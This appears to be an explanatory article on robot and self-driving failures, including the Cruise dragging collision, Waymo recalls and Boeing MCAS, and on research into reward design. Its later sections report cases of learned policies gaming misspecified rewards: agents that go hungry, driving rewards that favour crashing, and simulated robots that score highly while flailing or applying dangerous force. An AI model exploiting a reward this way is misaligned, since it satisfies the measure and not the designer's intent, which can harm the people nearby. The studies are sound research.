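*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) embeds a Reddit post of the video titled "Robot goes rogue and kicks child". According to the article's subheading, engineers believe the robot was working "as intended", but the article doesn't name or quote any engineers.

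If an operator pressed a button for a spinning kick, the robot's sensors helped it stay upright but had no part in the decision to kick, and the child was simply within reach. The kick would then be neither a misfire nor specification gaming, because the robot didn't choose it. The useful questions would be how well the operator could see the audience and how far away the children were standing.

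A robot that had decided to kick by itself could have produced exactly the same video. Suppose someone thinks, before watching, that there is a 90 percent chance that an operator chose the kick. If the clip would look the same either way, watching it should not change that estimate, however alarming the clip is. Information from outside the video, such as a recording of the operator's commands, could change it.

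In a video from December 2025, a Unitree G1 humanoid robot kicks the man who is controlling it. Futurism's *Hacky Sack* describes him standing next to the robot in a motion-capture suit, which records his movements, while the robot copies him after a delay of about a second. He takes up a kickboxing stance, and the robot then kicks him in the groin. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) presents this as an example of the risk of AI-driven robots malfunctioning. But with that delay, a person can throw a kick and then move into the path of the robot's copy, in which case the robot is working as intended. If the video had shown only the robot and the moment of impact, it would have looked like an attack.

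### How sharing distorts the picture

Even a large collection of genuine videos can give the wrong idea of how often robots thrash. Suppose people film 10,000 falls by humanoid robots, and the robot thrashes in 100 of them. Half of the thrashing videos spread widely, compared with one in a thousand of the others. The public then sees 50 videos with thrashing and about 10 without it. Thrashing appears in more than 80 percent of the falls people see, although it happened in only 1 percent of the falls filmed. Futurism's remark that G1 robots "often" thrash could therefore describe the widely seen videos accurately but greatly overstate how often the robots thrash.

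This bias matters less when the question is whether something can happen at all. If the February video is genuine, a falling G1 can injure someone standing beside it. An operator can decide to keep the audience further back without knowing how common this is or which controller was responsible.

Witnesses can make their reports more useful even without access to the robot's program. The vacuum's owner watched the behaviour more than once and noted what the app displayed, what the light was like and what happened when he moved the machine. A witness at a robot show could film both the robot and the person holding the remote, keep recording until someone switches the robot off, and write down the model. Anyone requesting the manufacturer's records would then at least know which robot and which few seconds to ask about.

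## What official investigations, recalls and failure records show

A robot's maker has the records of what its sensors registered and which rule it followed. Engineers used such records to reconstruct a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, in which a driverless taxi hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. The taxi drove on because its software applied a rule for pulling over after certain side impacts, even though the taxi had hit her with its front bumper.

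### The Cruise collision

The taxi belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, which hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published Exponent's analysis, heavily redacted, together with a law firm's report on how the company had dealt with regulators. Koopman (2024) merged the timelines from both documents in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

At about 9:29 p.m., the taxi was waiting at a red light with nobody on board, and a Nissan with a human driver was in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars set off across the junction. On the far side, a woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the taxi's lane and then paused in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

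| Time from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 seconds before | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph. The taxi is travelling at 17.6 mph in the next lane. |
| 0.78 seconds before | She lands in the taxi's lane, about 21.5 feet short of the point where it will hit her. |
| 0.3 seconds before | The taxi's software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time. |
| 0.25 seconds before | The software sends commands to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph. |
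| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 0.23 seconds after | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 seconds after | The taxi stops. |
| 1.83 seconds after | It starts moving again. |
| 8.8 seconds after | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. |

She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

The taxi had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute and had identified both her and the Nissan correctly. About two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the paths the taxi predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But its planning software checked only whether either would get in the taxi's way, not whether one would hit the other. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. The taxi eventually braked because something unidentified was in the road ahead.

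Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. She landed 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her, and the taxi had to start braking by then to avoid her completely. People take between 1.1 and 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect. Koopman objects that a computer doesn't need that long, and that the taxi had already detected her stopping in traffic and being hit by the Nissan. Exponent's own figures also suggest that the fastest human drivers might have avoided her. It estimates that people react to an unexpected hazard at night in 2 to 3 seconds, and a driver who reacted to the Nissan's collision in 2 seconds would have started braking 0.9 seconds before reaching her.

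### Why the taxi pulled over

Whoever was to blame for the impact, the taxi's next movement was its own. After a collision, Cruise's software estimated how serious it was and chose a fallback action. An emergency stop left the taxi where it was, while an "outermost lane stop" moved it to the edge of the road, out of the way of traffic. The choice depended partly on which side of the taxi the software thought had been hit. According to Exponent, the taxi came to pull over as follows:

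1. To locate the impact, the software looked up where it had been tracking the object just before contact.
2. The woman was on the ground and so close that the taxi's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only one raised leg. The leg was bent out towards the next lane.
3. The tracked position therefore put her beside the taxi instead of in front of it, and the software classified the collision as a side impact.
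4. For a side impact of this kind, the rule called for an outermost lane stop.
5. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. The software did not accept the spot as a place to stop, so the taxi drove on.

The software's failure to recognise the object as a person made no difference at this stage, because its collision rules treated everything except vehicles as a person. Exponent also found no broken sensor or software fault, so the pull-over was an unintended result of the software's normal operation.

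Pulling over after a crash is often sensible, because other traffic can hit a car that has stopped in its lane. Whether it is safer than staying put depends on the chance that someone is under the car. Suppose a car left in its lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a second crash, and that such a crash does as much harm as dragging a person. Pulling over is then safer only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 1,000.

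Flexible plastic posts lined the taxi's lane. If the taxi had brushed one with its door, the chance that a person was under the car would have been tiny. The chance is much higher when a small object disappears in front of a car travelling at 18 mph. A rule based only on the software's best guess about where the impact occurred would make the car pull over in both cases if that guess was "side". A better rule would also account for how uncertain the guess was. Cruise blacked out the details of its rule, so outsiders can't tell to what extent the rule already did this.

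The taxi's left-hand camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Two seconds into the pull-over, her body was resisting the taxi's motion enough to make its left front wheel spin. The left rear wheel's rotation then diverged from that of the other wheels. The software still had not recognised a person, but 5.8 seconds after the impact this divergence triggered a separate rule that stops the taxi when its driving ability seems impaired. Koopman notes that the taxi might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

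Koopman's main criticism of the fallback action is that the taxi moved again too soon, about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the taxi's video within about five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. He argues that the taxi should have needed their approval to move again. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that Cruise could have kept a safety driver in the car while the technology was in development.

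He also objects to the industry's term "minimal risk condition" for the state the taxi was meant to reach. The definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so the car need not compare that stop with the alternatives or account for the risk of getting there.

### What the recall changed

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars on 7 November 2023. The update keeps a car stationary after a collision like the one on 2 October. Cruise stated that an updated car would have remained stationary that day, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing file of an investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

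That statement came from the company, and the file contains no on-road results to support it. NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had left the taxi business. The recall also covered only the car's behaviour after a collision, and did not require the software to anticipate that a pedestrian might be thrown into the car's lane.

On 3 October, Cruise gave NHTSA a video that included the dragging, but did not mention the dragging in its written report. NHTSA later found that two of Cruise's reports had omitted it, and Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

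The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials. Cruise planned to let the video "speak for itself", but poor internet connections probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing it clearly. The firm concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. The US Attorney's Office later announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation.

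Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not those of General Motors. Exponent relied on Cruise for its data and says it cannot guarantee that the material was complete. The basic sequence of events is still well supported. A contractor photographed a trail of blood along the taxi's path, which is evidence of the dragging that doesn't depend on the taxi's records.

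### Waymo's recalls: failing to act

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has issued a series of recalls since 2025 for cars that carried on when they should have stopped. One in 2025 concerned collisions with gates and chains across the road. Four more from 2026 are easier to compare:

| Recall | What a car might do | Cars | Events behind the recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Drive into floodwater on a faster road | 3,791 | One car swept away |
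| June 2026 | Enter a freeway construction zone | 3,871 | At least 13 entries |
| November 2026 | Enter a closed freeway lane | 4,488 | 11 entries, no collisions |
| November 2026 | Leave a junction where an officer had stopped it | 4,488 | One collision |

Similar-looking failures came from different steps in the loop between sensors and motors. In Waymo's flooding case, the car detected the hazard but responded too weakly. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the recalled cars might slow down for standing water without stopping. The car that prompted the recall was empty when it entered a flooded 40 mph road in San Antonio on 20 April. Crews recovered it from beside a creek four days later, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Another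 empty Waymo had to be rescued from high water in the same city on 4 April.

Eight cars on freeways failed to identify lanes closed off by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Tiền Phong (Vietnamese newspaper) report on the November filings.

At the junction, the car recognised the police officer's signal and stopped correctly, but crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. When the traffic cleared, the car set off without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. Waymo found that its software had not kept applying the officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight. This is the weakness Gat identified in robots that rely on their current readings. The Cruise taxi similarly lost track of a woman after tracking her for half a minute.

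Waymo first responded to several of these problems by limiting where its cars could go. After the flood, it tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps. In May 2026 it restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix for construction zones, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). Such restrictions keep the cars away from conditions in which a rule is known to fail, but they leave the faulty rule in place.

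Restricting where a self-driving car operates works only if the company sets the limits correctly. Waymo adjusted its cars' operating limits on 6 November to keep them out of closed lanes, but on 9 November three more cars drove into construction areas marked with cones. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped using freeways across the United States, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports.

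A software fix can fail too. In November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that at least five of the violations happened after Waymo told the district it had fixed the software. The company filed a recall in December. Nearly a year later, NHTSA opened a further inquiry covering almost 3,000 cars, because most of the violations it knew about had happened after the supposed remedy.

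### The cost of stopping

A driverless car that stops whenever it is unsure can create new dangers. During power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars halted in traffic and caused gridlock, according to International Business Times UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). NHTSA had raised the same concern about Cruise three years earlier, warning in a document reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *ODI Resume* (2022) that a stranded car can obstruct emergency vehicles and put passengers at risk as they get out.

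Requiring approval from remote staff, as Koopman recommends after a collision, works best when requests come one at a time. If 10 people answer requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, a single car waits 30 seconds. If a power cut makes 300 cars ask at once, the last one waits 300 × 30 ÷ 10 = 900 seconds, or 15 minutes, blocking its lane. Such delays are a reason not to use the same fallback action for every kind of uncertainty. They are not a strong objection to requiring approval after a collision with a pedestrian, because those collisions are rare and seldom happen to many cars at once.

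Cars can also brake hard without good reason. NHTSA began investigating this problem in Cruise cars in December 2022. According to Insurance Journal (2024), the agency had received reports of three rear-end crashes with two injuries. It then analysed 7,632 cases in which Cruise's software had braked hard, and compared Cruise's data with information from five other operators. It concluded that the problem had contributed to 10 crashes. Smart Cities Dive reports that four of these crashes injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist.

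Cruise disputed that a recall was necessary but agreed to one in August 2024, covering all 1,194 of its robotaxis. Its updates changed how the software perceived objects, predicted their movements and planned the car's movements. NHTSA closed the case after Cruise presented data showing that hard braking had become less common. According to The Independent, the agency found no crashes associated with cars that had stopped inappropriately. Crash counts do not include other possible effects of those stops, such as delaying an ambulance.

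A badly fitted sensor can have a similar effect in ordinary cars. Ford recalled some 2023 and 2024 Escapes after finding that their radar had been misaligned since production. Justia's *FORD ESCAPE 2023* (2024) lists 209 cars in the United States that might mistake an object above the road for an obstacle in their path, and slow down or stop. The rule for stopping was sound, so realigning the radar should solve the problem. Transport Canada warns that the same misalignment can also stop automatic emergency braking from working properly. A car with this fault could therefore fail to brake for a pedestrian.

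In two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, a control rule kept acting on a false reading from one sensor. Boeing had added a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Each time the pilots brought the nose back up, the reading still met the rule's condition, so MCAS pushed the nose down again, more than 20 times. The second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, also followed a false angle reading. The two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's redesigned function compares both sensors and acts only once for each high-angle event.

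### Why counts are not rates

Neither the three crashes that led to NHTSA's hard-braking investigation nor the count of 7,632 hard-braking events is enough to establish how often Cruise cars braked needlessly. The problem could seem very rare from the crashes alone, or constant from the larger count. That count includes braking that may have been justified, and neither figure comes with the number of miles the cars had driven.

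The number of recalled cars is an even poorer guide to how often failures happen. Every car in a robotaxi fleet can run the same software, so one event may lead to the recall of them all. Waymo's flood recall covered 3,791 cars, and regulators estimated that 100 percent of them had the defect. Any of them might therefore have driven into deep water on a fast road, although very few had encountered such water.

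A failure rate needs a measure of exposure, such as miles, hours or the number of times a robot met the relevant situation. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 11 times over about 40 days. The company had reported more than half a million trips a week that spring, which works out to about 2.9 million trips in 40 days, or roughly 260,000 for each wrong entry. A passenger might care about that rate, but a road worker behind the cones would care how often the cars enter a closed lane when they encounter one. Most trips never go near a closed freeway lane. If only one trip in 10,000 did, an invented figure, there would have been about 290 encounters, and the cars would have wrongly entered the lane in nearly 4 percent of them.

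*How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies of ground robots that search-and-rescue teams and the military had used. The robots averaged 6 to 20 hours between failures, so one working eight hours a day would have failed about every one to three days. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They also include problems such as unstable controls and lost radio links, so they don't show how often a working robot misread its surroundings.

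Robotaxi files are the nearest recent equivalent, but they are incomplete in other ways. For NHTSA's investigation of how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, Cruise itself selected 2,759 reports as relevant. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, five ended in a collision, and three of those collisions caused an injury. The file doesn't include the distance the cars had driven. Quinn Emanuel gives a total of more than five million miles in its report but calls the October collision the first pedestrian injury in that distance, which is hard to reconcile with NHTSA's count of three.

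Cruise also estimated how often its pull-over rule might cause serious harm. Autonomous Vehicle International (2023) quotes the company as saying that a similar collision could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven about five million. If the true rate was one in 10 million, the expected number of such collisions in that distance was 0.5, and the chance of at least one was

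1 − *e*^(−0.5) ≈ 39 percent.

At a rate of one in 100 million miles, the chance of a collision within five million miles was only about 5 percent. The collision therefore makes the pessimistic end of Cruise's range more believable. But by the usual 95 percent calculation, one collision in five million miles is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 900,000 miles and one in 200 million. Cruise used simulations and past driving data to narrow this range, so its estimate depends on how accurate those simulations are.

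### Comparisons with human drivers

Waymo reports that its cars have 80 percent fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers do, 91 percent fewer that cause serious injury, and 92 percent fewer that involve pedestrians, according to company figures cited by BGR. A list of failures leaves out this comparison and can make robotaxis look more dangerous than the drivers they replace. Waymo's figures depend on how well its human benchmark matches the streets and conditions in which its cars drive, but the claimed differences are so large that the benchmark would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result.

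An average like this can hide mistakes that no attentive person would make. The taxi that hit a woman in San Francisco responded to the emergency about as well as a person would have until it stopped, but much worse after that. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably also have hit her, but that an alert one would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

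In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. The company says its car slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 before the impact. On those figures, the car had at most about (6 ÷ 17)² = 12 percent of its original energy left, because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed. Waymo claims that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, have both opened inquiries.

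Injury statistics also leave out dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody. Waymo's 11 entries into closed freeway lanes caused no collisions, so they did not affect its injury rate, although a road crew might have been working further along. The overall comparison with human drivers is what a city needs when deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but a fleet can have an excellent injury record while one of its rules fails regularly, so engineers working on closed-lane detection need to know how many closed lanes the cars passed and how many they entered.

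## How designers write robot objectives, and which remedies have been tested

A recall corrects a rule after it has failed on the road, but some researchers have studied the earlier stage, when designers decide what to reward. They found that even specialists often design the wrong rewards for very simple tasks.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 24 reinforcement learning practitioners how they had designed their most recent reward function. Ninety-two percent had used trial and error, writing a reward, training a policy on it, looking at the behaviour and adjusting the reward. The researchers then watched 30 people do this for an hour each. Most of the 30 were graduate students at US research universities, and all had studied or worked with reinforcement learning.

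Participants were asked to train a simulated agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at any step unless it ate on the step before, and it can't eat while thirsty. On each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger. Participants set four rewards, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

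A correct reward function gives the agent 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step, and all the available learning programs could learn from it. Even so, 97 percent of participants added rewards or penalties to guide the agent.

Booth and colleagues found the best policy for each submitted reward function and measured how well it did at the actual task. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53 percent) had written reward functions that didn't encode the task.

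One of them chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. As a ranking of how pleasant each condition is, this looks sensible, but the best policy under it is to stay at the water forever. Suppose the food is nine moves away, the furthest it can be on the smaller of the two grids in the study. A lucky trip, on which the agent doesn't get thirsty until it has eaten for ten steps, earns:

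- walking to the food while hungry: 9 × 0.3 = 2.7
- eating: 10 × 1 = 10
- walking back while hungry and thirsty: 9 × −1 = −9

That is 3.7 points in 28 steps. Staying at the water earns up to 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 points in the same time, and about 4.8 even if the agent is thirsty on one step in ten. An agent that maximises this reward will therefore stay at the water and go hungry.

Most participants (83 percent) chose reward values by judging how good each condition was at that moment. Only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time, although the learning program maximises the total. The designers of the bicycle that rode in circles had also overlooked how rewards accumulate.

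Bad luck may also have hidden some of the mistakes. Each training run placed the food and water at random, and a third of the possible placements put them in opposite corners, which was the harder layout. Someone who trained four agents had a roughly 20 percent chance, or (2/3)⁴, of never seeing it.

Trial and error can also fit a reward function too closely to one learning program. Of the 22 participants for whom Booth and colleagues could check this, 15 had tried a reward function that did much better with at least one standard program than the one they submitted. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained agents on 5,196 reward functions, then repeated the training with a different discount factor. The two rankings of the reward functions had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A designer who tunes a reward function until the robot behaves well may have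 to start again if the learning software changes.

The study used one toy task, and a company would give its engineers more than an hour. But a company's robot also needs far more than four numbers, so the study could understate the problem as easily as overstate it.

### Nineteen reward functions for driving

In an earlier audit, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) collected 19 published papers in which a program learned to drive, and studied ten in depth, mostly by writing to their authors. They applied eight checks, most of which can be done without training a driving program.

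| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of an outcome? | Yes in 13 of 19, arguably in 2 more |
| Does it rank outcomes differently from people? | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | Yes in 9 of 9 |
| Did trained cars exploit a loophole? | One mild case, nothing catastrophic |
| Is an important outcome missing? | No count |
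| Does it count one outcome twice? | No count |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes in all 8 that described their process |
| Is the published description incomplete? | Yes in 9 of 10 |

Rewarding a particular way of driving can backfire when circumstances change. In one of the 19 papers, the reward function penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

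For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives normally until it crashes halfway with one that never leaves its parking space. The car that crashes can easily score higher. If a car earns 1 point per metre on a 1-kilometre trip and loses 100 points for crashing, crashing halfway scores 500 − 100 = 400, while staying parked scores 0.

The third check asks how often a car could crash before staying parked would score better. Suppose arriving safely earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and crashing costs 50. If *p* is the chance of arriving safely, driving and parking score the same when

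10*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 0,

which gives *p* = 5/6. A car that crashes on slightly fewer than one trip in six still scores more by driving. If each trip is 10 kilometres and crashes happen halfway, that is five complete trips and one half trip, or 55 kilometres, for every crash. Raising this to a million kilometres would take a penalty of about a million points.

None of the nine driving reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined required safer driving than a drunk American aged 16 or 17 manages. Even under the strictest, driving would score better than staying parked if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimate those teenagers do. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

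Designers have reason to keep crash penalties small, since a program that has just started learning crashes constantly and a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty to its true value as the driving improves, which works only if the designer has recorded that value separately. Eight of the ten papers they studied in depth rewarded particular ways of driving to help the program learn, and none of the eight separated these rewards from the true objective.

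The audit covers academic research, so it doesn't show how car makers write objectives. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards. It adds that checking by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour is impractical for a task as complex as driving.

### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the second check into a number. A person ranks some possible outcomes, and a program counts how many pairs the reward function puts in the same order (*P*) and how many it puts in the opposite order (*Q*). Without ties, the score is

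(*P* − *Q*) ÷ (*P* + *Q*),

which runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Suppose a person prefers arriving to staying parked, and staying parked to crashing. A reward function that scores crashing above staying parked agrees on two pairs and disagrees on one, so it gets (2 − 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.33. Adding a potential-based bonus leaves the score unchanged if the outcomes share the same starting conditions.

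Eleven practitioners used this score to choose between reward functions for the food-and-water task. Their success rate at choosing functions that produced good policies rose by 41 percent compared with reading the functions alone, and nine of the eleven preferred having the score. They were choosing from a list, which is easier than writing a reward function from scratch. Booth and Knox also took part in this study, so much of the evidence on how people design rewards comes from one group of researchers.

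A perfect score shows agreement only on the outcomes that people ranked. The reward of 10 for arriving, 0 for parking and −50 for crashing ranks all three correctly and scores 1, although a robot maximising it would still drive if nearly one trip in six ended in a crash. Muslimani and colleagues also allow people to rank gambles, which can reveal this problem. A 90 percent chance of arriving with a 10 percent chance of crashing has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, more than the 0 for staying parked. If the person would rather stay parked, the reward function agrees with them on only five of the six pairs among the four options, and its score drops to 0.67.

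### Treating the written objective as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues assume that the designer will make mistakes. Their robot treats the written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. The function is good evidence for situations like those in which the designer tested it, but provides little information about others.

The method considers many candidates for the true objective. For each candidate *w*, it assumes that the probability of the designer writing a particular reward function is proportional to

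*e*^(β*V*).

Here *V* is the value under *w* of the behaviour produced by that reward function in the training environment. A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate.

In the main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass, and tests it on maps that contain only grass and dirt. Suppose the designer could have written either "avoid grass", which sends the robot on a detour costing 1 point, or "ignore grass", which sends it straight across. Crossing costs 3 points if grass matters and nothing if it doesn't. With β = 1, the probability that the designer would write "avoid grass" is:

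- if grass matters: *e*⁻¹ ÷ (*e*⁻¹ + *e*⁻³) ≈ 0.88
- if it doesn't: *e*⁻¹ ÷ (*e*⁻¹ + *e*⁰) ≈ 0.27

If both possibilities started out equally likely, reading "avoid grass" raises the probability that grass matters to 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.27), or about 77 percent.

The deployed robot then comes to a patch of lava. The training maps had no lava, so lava's value could not have changed how the robot behaved on those maps, and the designer was equally likely to write the same reward function whatever lava was worth. If −10, 0 and +10 were equally likely values for a square of lava before the robot read the reward function, they are still equally likely afterwards.

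A robot that knows it is uncertain about the value of lava may still cross it. Suppose each move loses 1 point, the direct route takes five moves and crosses one square of lava, and the detour takes nine moves. If the possible values of lava average 0, the direct route scores −5 on average and the detour scores −9, so a robot that goes by averages takes the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot compare worst cases. If lava could be worth as little as −10, the direct route could score −15 while the detour would still score −9, so the robot takes the detour.

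They tested this in simulation, training on maps without lava and then measuring how often the robot entered lava on maps where lava covered 5 percent of the squares. Robots that used the inference entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. This held even when the robot had no category for lava and received only a list of 50 numbers describing each square. All the methods did worse when a program first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the program was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target.

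In another version, two sensors gave matching readings throughout training, but on lava one gave the reading for the target and the other gave the reading for grass. A robot that followed the reward literally might head for the lava. The training maps gave no reason to trust one sensor over the other, so the robot that used the inference went to the target that both sensors identified.

A cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a giant pot of gold, and a vacuum built this way might refuse to cross a harmless new rug. They suggest having the robot ask the designer about cases it is unsure of. Their method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and it has to solve a planning problem many times.

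No person wrote the rewards in these tests, but Booth and colleagues' results give some idea of how real designers would compare. They found that participants' rewards were far more reliable in the easy layouts than in the hard ones, and they take this as support for the approach. But five of the 30 rewards failed even in the easy layouts. Many of the mistakes also had the same cause, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model treats errors as random. If a designer forgot that rewards add up, inferring their intent as though they had remembered will give the wrong result.

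Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied a related mistake, in which a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she didn't notice the cheap one. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she prefers the expensive one. In one of their simulations, a person demonstrated a route that crossed lava because the person had considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot assumed the person had also considered stopping short, which would have avoided the lava, and inferred a badly wrong reward.

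Freedman and colleagues tested robots that learned from demonstrations rather than written rewards, and that were wrong about which other demonstrations the person could have given. In the typical randomised test, these mistakes made no difference to the robot's behaviour, but in the worst cases the robot inferred the opposite of the truth. Inverse reward design has the same weakness, because it depends on knowing which other reward functions the designer could have written.

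### Penalties for known failures

Designers who know which behaviour they don't want can withhold the reward when it occurs. In *Shaping in Practice*, Heim, Ruppert and colleagues (2017) did this with a real robot leg that learned to hop while attached to a rotating boom. Its reward was its average speed, but an attempt earned nothing if the leg did something potentially damaging, such as landing on its ankle instead of its foot.

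Withholding the whole reward for an unintended movement is safer than deducting a fixed amount. Suppose a robot's reward equals its speed in metres a second, and it reaches 0.3 by hopping properly and 0.5 by scraping along on its ankle. With a deduction of 0.1, scraping would still earn more than hopping, at 0.4. With the whole reward withheld, hopping would earn more however fast the robot scraped along.

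However, a reward of zero doesn't show the learning program how to improve. A leg that falls over immediately gets the same reward as one that hops on the spot, although the second is much closer to success. The leg's controller had only two adjustable numbers, the middle position of the hip's swing and the size of the swing, so Heim and colleagues could map the reward for the whole range. Only 20 percent of the settings produced any reward. When training started from one of the others, the settings changed at random without improving.

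The team addressed this problem by removing some of the robot's weight at first. At 69 percent of full weight, 46 percent of the settings produced a reward. The leg learned to hop at that weight, then trained at an intermediate weight and finally at full weight. A typical session took about ten minutes.

The map also showed a cliff near the best settings, where the reward dropped suddenly to zero and the leg tended to crash violently. The penalty applies only beyond the edge, so training can still settle close to it. A worn spring or a different floor might then be enough to push the robot past the edge.

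A penalty also covers only what the designer foresaw. Heim and colleagues could check every combination of two numbers for problems, but nobody can do that for a humanoid whose policy is a large neural network.

### Rewards written by language models

A language model can do much of the trial and error in designing rewards. It reads a description of the task and often the simulator's code, then writes several reward functions as short programs. Another program trains a policy on each one and tests the resulting policies, and the language model revises the best reward function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, shows one round in which a simulated arm had to press a button. Of eight reward functions, the best led to success in 89 percent of attempts and the worst in none.

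A designer can add safety instructions, such as a limit on force, to the description. But the model still has to turn those instructions into code, and the resulting policy may not follow them. DrEureka, a method from 2024, extended the search beyond the reward to the conditions in which the simulated robot trains.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six such methods and tested 30 variations on them, all in simulation. Only four of the variations clearly helped. Two of its authors then watched videos of the trained robots to check whether high scores meant good behaviour.

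Nine of 67 policies for the simulated humanoid's walking and crawling tasks reached at least 75 percent of the score on the benchmark's reward function. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly. To check whether training caused this, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both got comparable scores, so the problem was the benchmark's reward function.

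The most worrying case was a simulated robot arm meant to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the benchmark's main reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 300-kilogram object. It scored poorly on a second reward function that represents patients' preferences, so checking both would have revealed the problem.

Unlike the force measurement, the naturalness scores depend on the opinions of two raters, who are too few to settle what looks natural. They gave the humanoid the lowest possible score in 70 of 73 ratings, but across all the tasks they agreed much less about naturalness than about whether the robot had completed the task.

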